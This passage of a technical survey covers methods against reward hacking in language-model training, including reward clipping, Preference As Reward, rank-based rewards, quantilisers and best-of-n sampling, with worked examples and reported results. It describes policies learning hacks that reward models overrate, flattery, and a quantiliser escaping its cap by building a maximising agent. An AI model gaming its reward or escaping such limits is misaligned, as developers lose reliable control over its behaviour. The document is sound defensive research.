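DPO can also use an ensemble, even though it has no separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one LoRA version of the policy on each, using a slightly more cautious form of the DPO objective. The combined policy, PEPO, gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it, after a correction that puts the members on a common scale.

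We can easily sample from these probabilities, even though we can't calculate them for every possible response. If we ignore the correction, the procedure draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member assigns to it, divided by the probability assigned by the member it was drawn from. Otherwise it draws again, so prompts on which the members disagree take longer to answer. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes a cautious imitator that also uses the lowest probability, but asks a human for help where PEPO draws again.

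Barla and colleagues prove that, when the numbers of prompts and responses are finite, PEPO needs good coverage of only one good policy. Unlike the guarantee for χPO, theirs does not require the preference data to come from the reference policy. They also report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Training each ensemble member on separate data makes the members' chance errors more independent, but each member learns from fewer examples, which is why Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data. Splitting the data does not correct for a preference that all the annotators share.

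Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use disagreement to adjust the KL penalty instead of the reward. If σ²(y) is the variance of the members' scores for a response, their method maximises the average of

$$\bar r(y)-\beta\,\sigma^2(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The policy can then move further towards responses with reliable scores than towards those with disputed ones. In a simulated problem with three responses, the worst response had the least reliable score. Ordinary optimisation had a 39% chance of making the policy worse than at the start, and taking the variance into account reduced this to 0.15%. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a closely related method is never more likely than the ordinary one to do worse than the starting policy. However, their proof requires the new limit on movement to be at least as tight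 as the old one for every response, so some of the added safety comes from moving less.

This method is also more vulnerable to shared errors than an ensemble with an ordinary KL penalty. If all members overrate a hack by the same amount, the variance is zero and the KL penalty on that hack disappears. In the three-response example, a policy trained this way would always give the hack if all five members scored it at 5, whereas an ordinary KL penalty with β = 3.2 would hold it to 0.5% of responses.

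## What does clipping or reshaping the reward achieve?

An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share, but capping the reward can reduce the harm from such an error. If the reward is capped, the policy gains nothing by pushing a score past the cap. The simplest method, reward clipping, replaces each score r with min(r, c), where c is the cap. Other methods compress the scores smoothly towards a maximum or replace them with ranks. How well these methods work depends on where the limit falls relative to the scores of honest answers.

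### Clipping rewards and clipping ratios

Unlike reward clipping, PPO's clipping of probability ratios limits the size of each update but leaves the reward unchanged, so over many updates the policy can still move towards outputs with extreme scores.

Reward clipping changes the score itself. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, a study of how language models learn to write overlong answers, give the usual form:

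$$\mathrm{clip}\big(r(y),-c,\,c\big)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The clip applies only to the reward, so the KL term can still grow as large as it needs to.

A clipped reward cannot have heavy tails, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by B, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to B√(KL/2). With clipping, the earlier policy that gained 100 points at a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats could gain at most 3% of B.

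Clipping doesn't correct the reward model's errors. A hack that scores just below the ceiling keeps its full score, and one that scores far above it still receives the maximum.

### Where to put the ceiling

In the three-response example, a ceiling of 1 makes the hack tie with the good answer, while a ceiling of 2 leaves it a point ahead. The KL-optimal policies are very different:

| β | Hack, ceiling 1 | True reward, ceiling 1 | Hack, ceiling 2 | True reward, ceiling 2 |
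|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.220 | 0.6% | 0.199 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.427 | 3.2% | 0.275 |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 0.887 | 58.3% | −2.52 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.940 | 99.5% | −4.97 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.0% | 0.941 | 100% | −5 |

With a ceiling of 1, weakening the penalty removes the ordinary answer and keeps the other two in their original proportions, 100 to 1. The true reward approaches (0.1 − 0.005)/0.101 ≈ 0.941, far above the 0.108 a KL penalty achieves alone. A quantiliser works in roughly the same way, sampling from the top responses in their reference proportions.

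With a ceiling of 2, the highest true reward is 0.276, reached near β = 0.52, and if the KL penalty is weak enough, the policy produces only the hack. Setting the ceiling slightly wrong matters less if β is not too small. For example, with a ceiling of 1.1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is still 0.84.

A ceiling can also be too low. Suppose 0.3 of the ordinary answer's probability belonged to a mediocre answer with proxy and true rewards of 0.5. A ceiling of 0.5 would give the mediocre answer the same clipped reward as the good one, and the true reward would approach only 0.61 as β fell.

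In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that capping the reward can weaken optimisation when a reward model steers a fixed language model as it writes. With one steering method, the cap lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96, barely above the unsteered model's 2.95. With another, it raised the score slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. The same reward model did both the steering and the scoring, so these scores measure how much the cap weakened optimisation, not whether the answers got worse.

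### Why clipping still needs a KL penalty

The limit of 0.941 applies as β approaches zero, but not when β is exactly zero. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the good answer and one that always gives the hack both earn the maximum clipped reward, so the objective doesn't favour the first. Any KL penalty, however small, favours whichever of the equally rewarded responses were already common before optimisation, and these are usually fluent and sensible.

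A ceiling on the reward also makes the KL penalty more effective. The optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective, so β times its KL cannot exceed its gain in reward. The ceiling limits that gain to at most B, so the KL is at most B/β. Wang, Lin and colleagues use a bound of this order to justify treating B as a control on drift.

Reward clipping and the KL penalty partly substitute for each other. Chen and colleagues trained policies with many combinations of settings and compared their win scores at equal response lengths. Without reward clipping, a larger KL coefficient β kept answers shorter but also lowered the win score. With clipping, β made little difference at lengths near the starting model's. A well-chosen reward ceiling improved PPO's results there, while a ceiling of 1 hindered learning in ReMax, a simpler training algorithm.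 Tighter ratio clipping in PPO gained about 2.5 points when rewards were unclipped, but its effect was more complicated when they were clipped. Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing these settings together. Excess length is only one symptom of reward hacking, so the study is weak evidence that a KL penalty is unnecessary against other kinds of hacking.

A reward with a ceiling need not preserve the differences between scores below it. Wang, Lin and colleagues look for the reward between 0 and B that gives the best KL-optimal policy, assuming that the original scores measure exactly what users want. They prove that this reward is B for every response whose original score is above a threshold and 0 for every response below it. The threshold equals the resulting policy's average original score, so it rises as B/β grows.

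With an imperfect reward model, this rule can fail abruptly. In the three-response example, the threshold stays below the good answer's score until B/β reaches about 5.4, where the true reward is 0.905. Just above that value, the threshold exceeds the good answer's score, so only the hack receives B and the true reward drops to about −0.84.

Kwa and colleagues also warn against applying a limit to the average reward instead of each response's reward. Suppose a developer maximises the sigmoid of the average reward minus a KL penalty. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy can add 100 to the average reward at almost no KL, and the sigmoid of 100 is practically 1, its maximum. Any near-optimal policy must therefore have almost no KL and, if the true reward is light-tailed, almost no gain in true reward. If the developer instead applied the sigmoid to each response's reward, the rare responses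 that raise the average by 100 could add almost nothing to the objective.

### Measuring from a reference answer

A fixed ceiling may not suit every prompt, because Bradley–Terry scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A ceiling of 1 might be above the scores of all honest answers to one question and below the scores of all honest answers to another. One remedy is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt before applying any limit.

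Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived an early version of this from a definition of the goal. They call a response good if annotators would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, and want the policy to favour responses in proportion to a power of the probability that they are good. A KL-optimal policy multiplies reference probabilities by e^{u/β}, where u is the reward it trains on, so u should be the logarithm of that probability:

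$$u(y)=\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The transformed score is almost linear in the raw score for answers far below the reference, and flattens towards zero for answers far above it. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by about ten, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably tell two such answers apart anyway.

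The transformation also helps when there are several goals. One response might beat the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, because adding the logarithms of the two probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

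For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the reference reward at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt, and for harmlessness they used the scores of stock refusals. Policies trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons at every KL distance, according to two separate evaluators. They also relied less on two known shortcuts, answering in lists and telling the user to consult a professional.

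Neither step of the method worked alone. Subtracting the reference score on its own doesn't change the KL-optimal policy, because the score is a constant that cancels. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score made results worse.

### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid without the logarithm, and average it over M answers from the reference policy:

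$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m})\big).$$

This method is called Preference As Reward (PAR) because, under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the reward model's estimated probability that an annotator would prefer the new response to the reference answer. The result lies between 0 and 1. It rises most steeply where the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts, and then levels off.

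Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data and compared PAR with other methods. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results. The win rates are against the starting model, with a correction for length:

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
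| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred at the 85th percentile | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping's very poor result is probably due more to the moving ceiling than to clipping in general. As the policy's scores rise, their running mean raises the ceiling. In separate runs with fixed ceilings, Fu and colleagues found that a lower ceiling reduced hacking and raised the win rate. Increasing the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

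All the runs in the table used a KL weight of only 0.005. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so this weight was at least four times as strong relative to PAR's reward as relative to the raw score. Some of PAR's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty, and the table has no run that combines raw scores with a well-tuned KL weight. It also has no ensemble that penalises disagreement between reward models, and WARM cannot apply such a penalty.

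PAR's advantage was clearer in longer training. Over a second pass through the data, its win rate stayed fairly steady while those of WARM and min–max rescaling fell. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that training keeps producing good checkpoints for longer, so the developer can stop when the reward levels off instead of having to find a brief peak in performance. PAR worked about as well with one reference answer as with ten.

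They attribute much of this to the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict future reward, which has trouble learning from very large rewards. Their formal bound on the variance of returns is too loose to show this, since it allows a variance of a million at their discount factor of 0.999. GRPO provides better evidence, because it has no critic and PAR mattered less there. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%. But GRPO also rescales rewards itself, which undoes any change of scale, so these results also fit the explanation that PAR strengthens the effective penalty.

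The sigmoid also keeps responses in the order the reward model ranked them, so a hack that scored above a good answer still does. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the reward model's preference probability tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8, and PAR still rewards the policy for raising it further.

### Ranks instead of scores

Rank-based rewards ignore the size of the scores altogether. The reward for a response is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

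$$r_q(y)=P_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r(y')\le r(y)\big).$$

In the three-response example, the ordinary answer gets 0.899, the good answer 0.999 and the hack 1. The hack is now only 0.001 ahead of the good answer, because so few reference responses lie between them. The table compares the main transformations, with the ordinary answer as the reference for the two sigmoid methods:

| Reward | Ordinary answer | Good answer | Hack | Best true reward | Best β |
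|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.108 | 3.2 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.242 | 0.14 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.01 | 0.347 | 0.16 |
| Rank | 0.899 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.934 | 0.01 |
| Ceiling of 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.941 | near 0 |

Using the rank works almost as well as clipping at the ideal ceiling, and the developer doesn't need to know what honest answers score. The hack still overtakes the good answer, but only when β is below about 0.0002.

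Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), use ranks for a different reason. They want to fit the KL-optimal policy directly by regression on individual responses, which requires the normalising total Z. With normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, they calculate that estimating Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. If the scores are continuous, however, the ranks of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is the same for every prompt:

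$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

The formula also limits the density ratio, which is highest for the top-ranked response, at e^{1/β}/Z, or about 1/β when β is small. At β = 0.1, training can make a response at most about ten times as likely, however much the reward model overrates it. This limit also applies to rare responses that really are excellent. Matrenok and colleagues describe the resulting policy as approximating best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1.

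In practice, QRPO estimates a response's rank from a few reference responses, between 1 and 20 in the paper's experiments. With three, the reward has only four possible values. Every response that beats all three earns the maximum, so the reward stops increasing once a response beats the best one in the sample.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, QRPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 50.6% on one dataset and 49.8% on another, while DPO's was 47.7% and 39.4%. The gaps were smaller with a Mistral model, where QRPO reached 44.4% and DPO 42.1% on the first dataset, and both reached 38.8% on the second. On LeetCode problems, QRPO's solutions passed an average of 32.7% of tests and DPO's passed 30.2%, a gap not much larger than the spread between runs.

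QRPO also showed less bias towards long answers than DPO, but its use of ranks was probably not the cause, because REBEL, which trains on differences between raw scores, showed equally little bias. Both QRPO and REBEL use scores from a reward model that its developers had corrected for length, and Matrenok and colleagues suggest that DPO loses this correction when it reduces the scores to preferences. None of these tests measured how the methods behave under prolonged optimisation.

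Other methods start from ranks and reshape them further. *InfAlign* (2024) adapts the reward to how the developer will sample from the finished model, since a reward that is ideal for single answers is not ideal if users will see the best of four. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for the KL-optimal policy when the goal is the highest expected rank among k attempts. They want to keep a model from concentrating on problems it can already solve, so they care more about reducing the reward for easy prompts than about limiting hacking.

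### When users want different things

Clipping also appears in a theoretical debate about averaging over people. The Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators as one typical person. If 60% of users slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B, B may have the higher average utility even though A wins most comparisons. A trained policy's distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the policy achieves, so a distortion of 1 is ideal.

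*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz et al., 2025) showed that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with κ, the Bradley–Terry parameter for how sharply annotators' choices follow their utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney et al.) analysed RLHF with reward clipping and traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those of the reference policy. It proved that, in a representative range of KL strengths, the distortion is of order κL up to logarithmic factors, where L bounds the log density ratio between the two sources. If the preference data come from the reference policy, the distortion is of order κ, which no method can improve by more than a constant factor.

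This result is more reassuring for RLHF, but it does not mean that clipping resolves disagreements between users. A distortion of order κ can still be large. The improvement comes from matching the data to the reference policy, a match that χPO's guarantee also requires.

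## What do quantilisers and softened best-of-n guarantee?

Clipping the reward at the right ceiling keeps the good answer and the hack in their original proportions. A quantiliser does this without a ceiling, by sampling at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's responses, as ranked by the reward model. However wrong the reward model is, no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's. Best-of-n has a similar but looser cap, which rises as n grows.

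### How a quantiliser chooses

Taylor's 2016 paper defines quantilisers for any trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. For a language model the natural choice is the reference policy. Rank its responses to a prompt by proxy reward and find the score t that separates the top fraction q from the rest. The quantiliser's policy is

$$\pi_q(y)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/q & \text{if } r(y)>t,\\ 0 & \text{if } r(y)<t,\end{cases}$$

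and responses that score exactly t share whatever probability remains. At q = 1 this is the reference policy itself, and as q approaches zero it becomes a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response.

The cap follows almost directly. Responses above the threshold have a density ratio of exactly 1/q. Those at the threshold have at most that, because the responses at or above it have a total reference probability of at least q. If h(y) ≥ 0 is the harm that a response does, then

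$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[h]=\sum_y \pi_q(y)\,h(y)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,h(y)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h].$$

The guarantee doesn't depend on which responses are harmful or on the shape of the error's tail. MIRI illustrates the idea with a system told to cure cancer, which might reduce cancer deaths by spreading some other fatal disease. If the trusted distribution makes that plan very unlikely, a quantiliser is unlikely to choose it, even if it scores well.

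### The best rule when the harm is unknown

Taylor also proved that quantilisers are optimal in a certain sense. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a version of the proof. Suppose the proxy never underrates a response, and the developer knows only that it overrates the reference policy's responses by at most k on average. A quantiliser's average true reward is then at least its average proxy reward minus k/q.

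For any other policy, let ρ be its largest density ratio. In the worst case, all the overrating falls on the response with that ratio, and the policy loses kρ. A quantiliser with q = 1/ρ loses no more than that. It also has the highest proxy reward of any policy whose ratios do not exceed ρ, because it gives the top responses as much probability as that limit allows. So for every policy, there is a quantiliser whose guarantee is at least as good.

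In the three-response example, the hack has a probability of 0.001 and the proxy overrates it by 10, so k is 0.01. The guarantee is highest at q = 0.101, which keeps the good answer and the hack but drops the ordinary answer. A developer doesn't need to know k precisely, since any estimate between 0.004 and 0.105 leads to the same q. If the estimate is below 0.004, however, the best guarantee appears to be at q = 0.001, where the quantiliser always gives the hack.

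The guarantee depends on the assumption about underrating. If the proxy can underrate some responses by any amount, a small average error may result from a huge overrating of one response and a huge underrating of another cancelling out. Carey proves that only the reference policy then has any guarantee. If the underrating is at most c, the quantiliser keeps a guarantee, but it is lower by c(1 − q)/q. If only the overrating has a limit, either pure optimisation or the unchanged reference policy has the best guarantee, and a quantiliser in between has a worse one.

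### The same KL without the cap

If no scores tie at the threshold, every response a quantiliser can give has a density ratio of 1/q relative to the reference policy, so the quantiliser's KL divergence from that policy is exactly log(1/q). For q = 0.1 that is 2.3 nats.

A KL budget of 2.3 nats is much more permissive than a 0.1-quantiliser. The quantiliser can give the hack in the example at most 1% of the time, while a policy within the budget could give it up to 43% of the time. For a response with a reference probability of one in a trillion, the quantiliser's limit is one in 100 billion, but the KL budget allows up to 9.5%.

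Exponential tilting gives the highest proxy reward for a given KL divergence from the reference policy, the chi-squared optimum for a given average density ratio, and a quantiliser for a given largest density ratio. The best measure of drift to limit depends on what the developer knows about the reward model's errors. Limiting the largest ratio suits a developer who trusts the reference policy to do little harm on average but knows nothing about where the errors lie.

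### The example by selection

Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy, so it multiplies expected harm by at most n. Choosing at random among the top k of the n draws lowers this limit to n/k. This is a practical way to approximate a quantiliser, and the n/k limit holds exactly even though the ranking comes from a finite sample.

For the three-response example, the rules give:

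| Rule | Good answer | Hack | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 20.0% | 0.2% | 0.210 | 0.190 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.101 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.040 | 0.941 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 1.400 | 0.40 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 5 | −5 |
| Best of 4 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 0.363 | 0.323 |
| Best of 30 | 92.9% | 3.0% | 1.077 | 0.78 |
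| Best of 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 1.381 | 0.43 |
| Best of 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 3.529 | −2.79 |

Best-of-n peaks at about 0.784, with n = 27, and does worse than the reference policy from n = 164 onwards. It does worse than the quantiliser because it selects the hack over the good answer whenever both appear. At n = 30, the hack is about 30 times as common as under the reference policy and the good answer only about 9 times as common, whereas the quantiliser at q = 0.101 makes both 9.9 times as common.

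The example suits a quantiliser particularly well, because the good answer is a hundred times as common as the hack and only two kinds of response lie above the cut. Again, the proxy reward can't be used to tell when q is too small, because it keeps rising as q falls past the best value.

### What the cap leaves open

A factor of 1/q is only reassuring if the reference policy does very little harm. If 10% of its responses are harmful, a 0.1-quantiliser may give only harmful ones. Some hacks are also more common than the behaviour the developer wants. A model that flatters users in a third of its answers and corrects their mistakes in a tenth of them will probably flatter more often when quantilised with a reward model that scores flattery highly.

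*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, raises the related question of where a trusted distribution would come from. It also criticises q because lowering it seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The table shows this pattern, as the true reward is 0.941 at q = 0.101 but falls below the reference policy's at about q = 0.0066.

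The cap can also fail when a quantiliser is applied to each choice separately. Suppose some harm requires ten unusual steps in a row, each with a 1% probability under the reference policy. The reference policy would take all ten with probability 10⁻²⁰, but a 0.01-quantiliser applied to each step could take them every time, because the ten factors of 100 multiply. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilising whole plans would restore the cap of 1/q, but the agent would then have to rank complete plans. The cap would also limit how much the agent could improve on the reference policy, since good plans could become at most 1/q times as likely over the whole task.

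Training in stages causes the same multiplication. If a developer makes a 0.1-quantiliser, treats it as the new reference policy and applies 0.1-quantilisation again with the same scores, the result is a 0.01-quantiliser of the original policy. In the example, the first round gives a true reward of 0.94, the second 0.40 and the third −5. Resetting the reference under a KL penalty has a similar effect. One stage at β = 5 raises the true reward slightly, to 0.106, but five such stages, each penalised for distance from the previous stage's policy, produce the same policy as a single stage at β = 1, with a true reward of −0.36. Resets can still be useful, but the developer has to measure the total distance from the original policy to know what protection remains.

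A quantiliser might also escape the cap by building another agent. Maximising is a good way to meet most goals, so a system that only aims for a satisfactory result may still delegate to a maximiser. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will rarely do this if its trusted distribution makes delegation unlikely. That protects against a single act of delegation, but *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no particular reason to preserve quantilisation in the agents it does build, or in later versions of itself.

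### The cost in performance

The cap applies to rare improvements as well as rare harms. If a proof that solves a hard problem has a reference probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantiliser finds it with probability at most one in 100,000 per attempt. It can find the proof regularly only if q is near one in a million, which allows expected harm up to about a million times that of the reference distribution.

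The performance lost on ordinary tasks depends on the spread of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a 0.1-quantiliser's responses average 1.75 standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. Lowering q to 0.001 nearly doubles this gain, to 3.37 standard deviations, but weakens the cap a hundredfold.

According to Google DeepMind's safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), quantilisers are probably not worth this drawback. The paper describes the intuition behind them, which is that reward hacks take more optimisation to find than the desired behaviour does. Its objection is that a quantiliser limits an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where the reward is accurate. This is a judgement about likely drawbacks rather than a measurement, and the paper notes that researchers have not tested most methods of this kind on frontier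 systems.

The objection is strongest for agents that have to find new solutions. It is weaker where the reference policy is already competent, because the developer then needs only a modest improvement. A developer could also quantilise only the decisions where a mistake would be serious. Taylor similarly suggested specifying a restricted domain in which the quantiliser should have a low impact, instead of requiring a low impact overall.

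### Quantilising against corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adapts quantilisation to an agent that moves between states and sees false rewards in some of them. The agent first explores every state. It then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays.

Suppose that at most m of the S states are corrupt, and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states have an observed reward of δ or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most m/((1 − δ)S), and any other choice earns at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/S), at which the agent's long-run loss per step, compared with the best possible, is at most

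$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{m/S}\right)^2.$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06. An ordinary reinforcement learner can lose nearly everything under the same conditions, because a corrupt state may have the highest observed reward.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs:

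| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Every quantiliser beat ordinary Q-learning, which spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The formula recommends δ = 0.8 here, which was the best of the three thresholds with four goal tiles and the worst with one or two. This fits the theorem's assumption, since a threshold of 0.8 requires a fifth of the tiles to look highly rewarding, and only four goals are enough for that. Results varied greatly between runs (the quantilisers' standard deviations ranged from 0.18 to 0.45), as one would expect when an agent commits to a single random choice.

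Softmax Q-learning also acts randomly, but this does not protect it. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to the same corrupt state. Random actions then usually end in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser that samples states visits the two equally often. A quantiliser that sampled actions uniformly would do as badly as softmax. Random sampling therefore protects the agent only if the base distribution makes corrupt outcomes rare. The general version of their algorithm ensures that the policies it samples earn their rewards in different states, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every possible policy.

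Carey tried quantilisers on three control tasks, training them to imitate only the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In one task, the proxy rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. In another, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finishing line. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

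The quantilisers achieved a higher true reward than the reinforcement learner on all three tasks. But they clearly improved on plain imitation of all the demonstrations only for the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it on the other two tasks. Only the pinball game met the conditions for a guarantee. An imitator trained on the top 1% of demonstrations has few examples and copies them imperfectly, so its real density ratios may exceed 1/q. Sampling from a language model and discarding the lower-scoring responses avoids this problem, because the model's responses are exact samples from the reference policy.

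### When is best-of-n good enough?

For language models, best-of-n is far more common than quantilisation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how well it can do with an imperfect reward model. Let ε again be the reward model's typical error, R the range of rewards, and C the average density ratio of some better policy that we would like to match. Up to constants, once n is large enough compared with C, the shortfall of best-of-n in true reward is at most

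$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

The first term falls as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second rises, because best-of-n can have density ratios as high as n and can therefore magnify the reward model's typical error by a factor of √n. A better proof could not remove the second term, because for every n, Huang, Block and colleagues construct a reward model with typical error ε on which best-of-n loses about ε√n, up to logarithmic factors.

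With the best n, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ε√C. Some methods can come within a constant factor of this limit, but best-of-n in general cannot, and its guarantee gets worse relative to the limit as reward models improve. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit also falls by a factor of 1,000, while the shortfall guaranteed for best-of-n falls by a factor of only about 100.

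Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method if the largest density ratio of the policy to be matched is close to its average, as it is when answers are simply right or wrong. If 5% of the reference policy's answers are right, a policy that samples only from those has a ratio of 20 on each of them, so the average and largest ratios are the same. About 20 log(R/ε) draws are then enough. When quality comes in degrees, the policy to be matched may strongly favour a few excellent answers, and its largest ratio can be exponentially larger than its average. In that case n is a poor control, because raising it to find those answers also weakens the only limit on hacking.

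### Pessimism by rejection sampling

InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang, Block and colleagues propose, has separate settings for computation and caution. It samples from the chi-squared-optimal policy without any training. We can write that policy's density ratio for each response as a weight

$$w(y)=\max\{0,\,(r(y)-\lambda)/\beta\},$$

where λ is a constant set in the first of the method's four steps:

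1. Draw N responses from the reference policy, score them, and choose λ so that their average weight is 1.
2. Calculate M = (R − λ)/β, the largest weight that any response could have.
3. Draw up to N new responses, one at a time, and accept each with probability w(y)/M.
4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one more draw from the reference policy.

In the three-response example with β = 0.105, the exact value of λ is zero. If the highest possible score is 5, M is 47.6. The method then never accepts the ordinary answer, accepts the good answer 20% of the time when it is drawn, and always accepts the hack. It matches the chi-squared policy's true reward of 0.714 and takes about 48 draws on average.

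In general, the number of draws needed grows as R/β, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas for rejection sampling from a KL-optimal policy it grows as e^(R/β).

The guarantee has the same form as χPO's, with a shortfall of about ε√C when β is well chosen, so it reaches the limit that best-of-n misses. For any fixed β, extra draws cannot push performance below the guaranteed level, though accuracy may still fall towards that level from above. As with χPO, the best β depends on quantities that a developer usually doesn't know.

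Huang, Block and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and competition problems (MATH). The table shows how much each raised the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, in per cent, with a budget of 8,192 draws. The reward models run from the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, to the largest, with 7 billion:

| Task and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
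|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 ± 4.8 | 14.3 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 5.6 | 21.1 ± 5.6 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 ± 3.8 | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 41.5 ± 4.3 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

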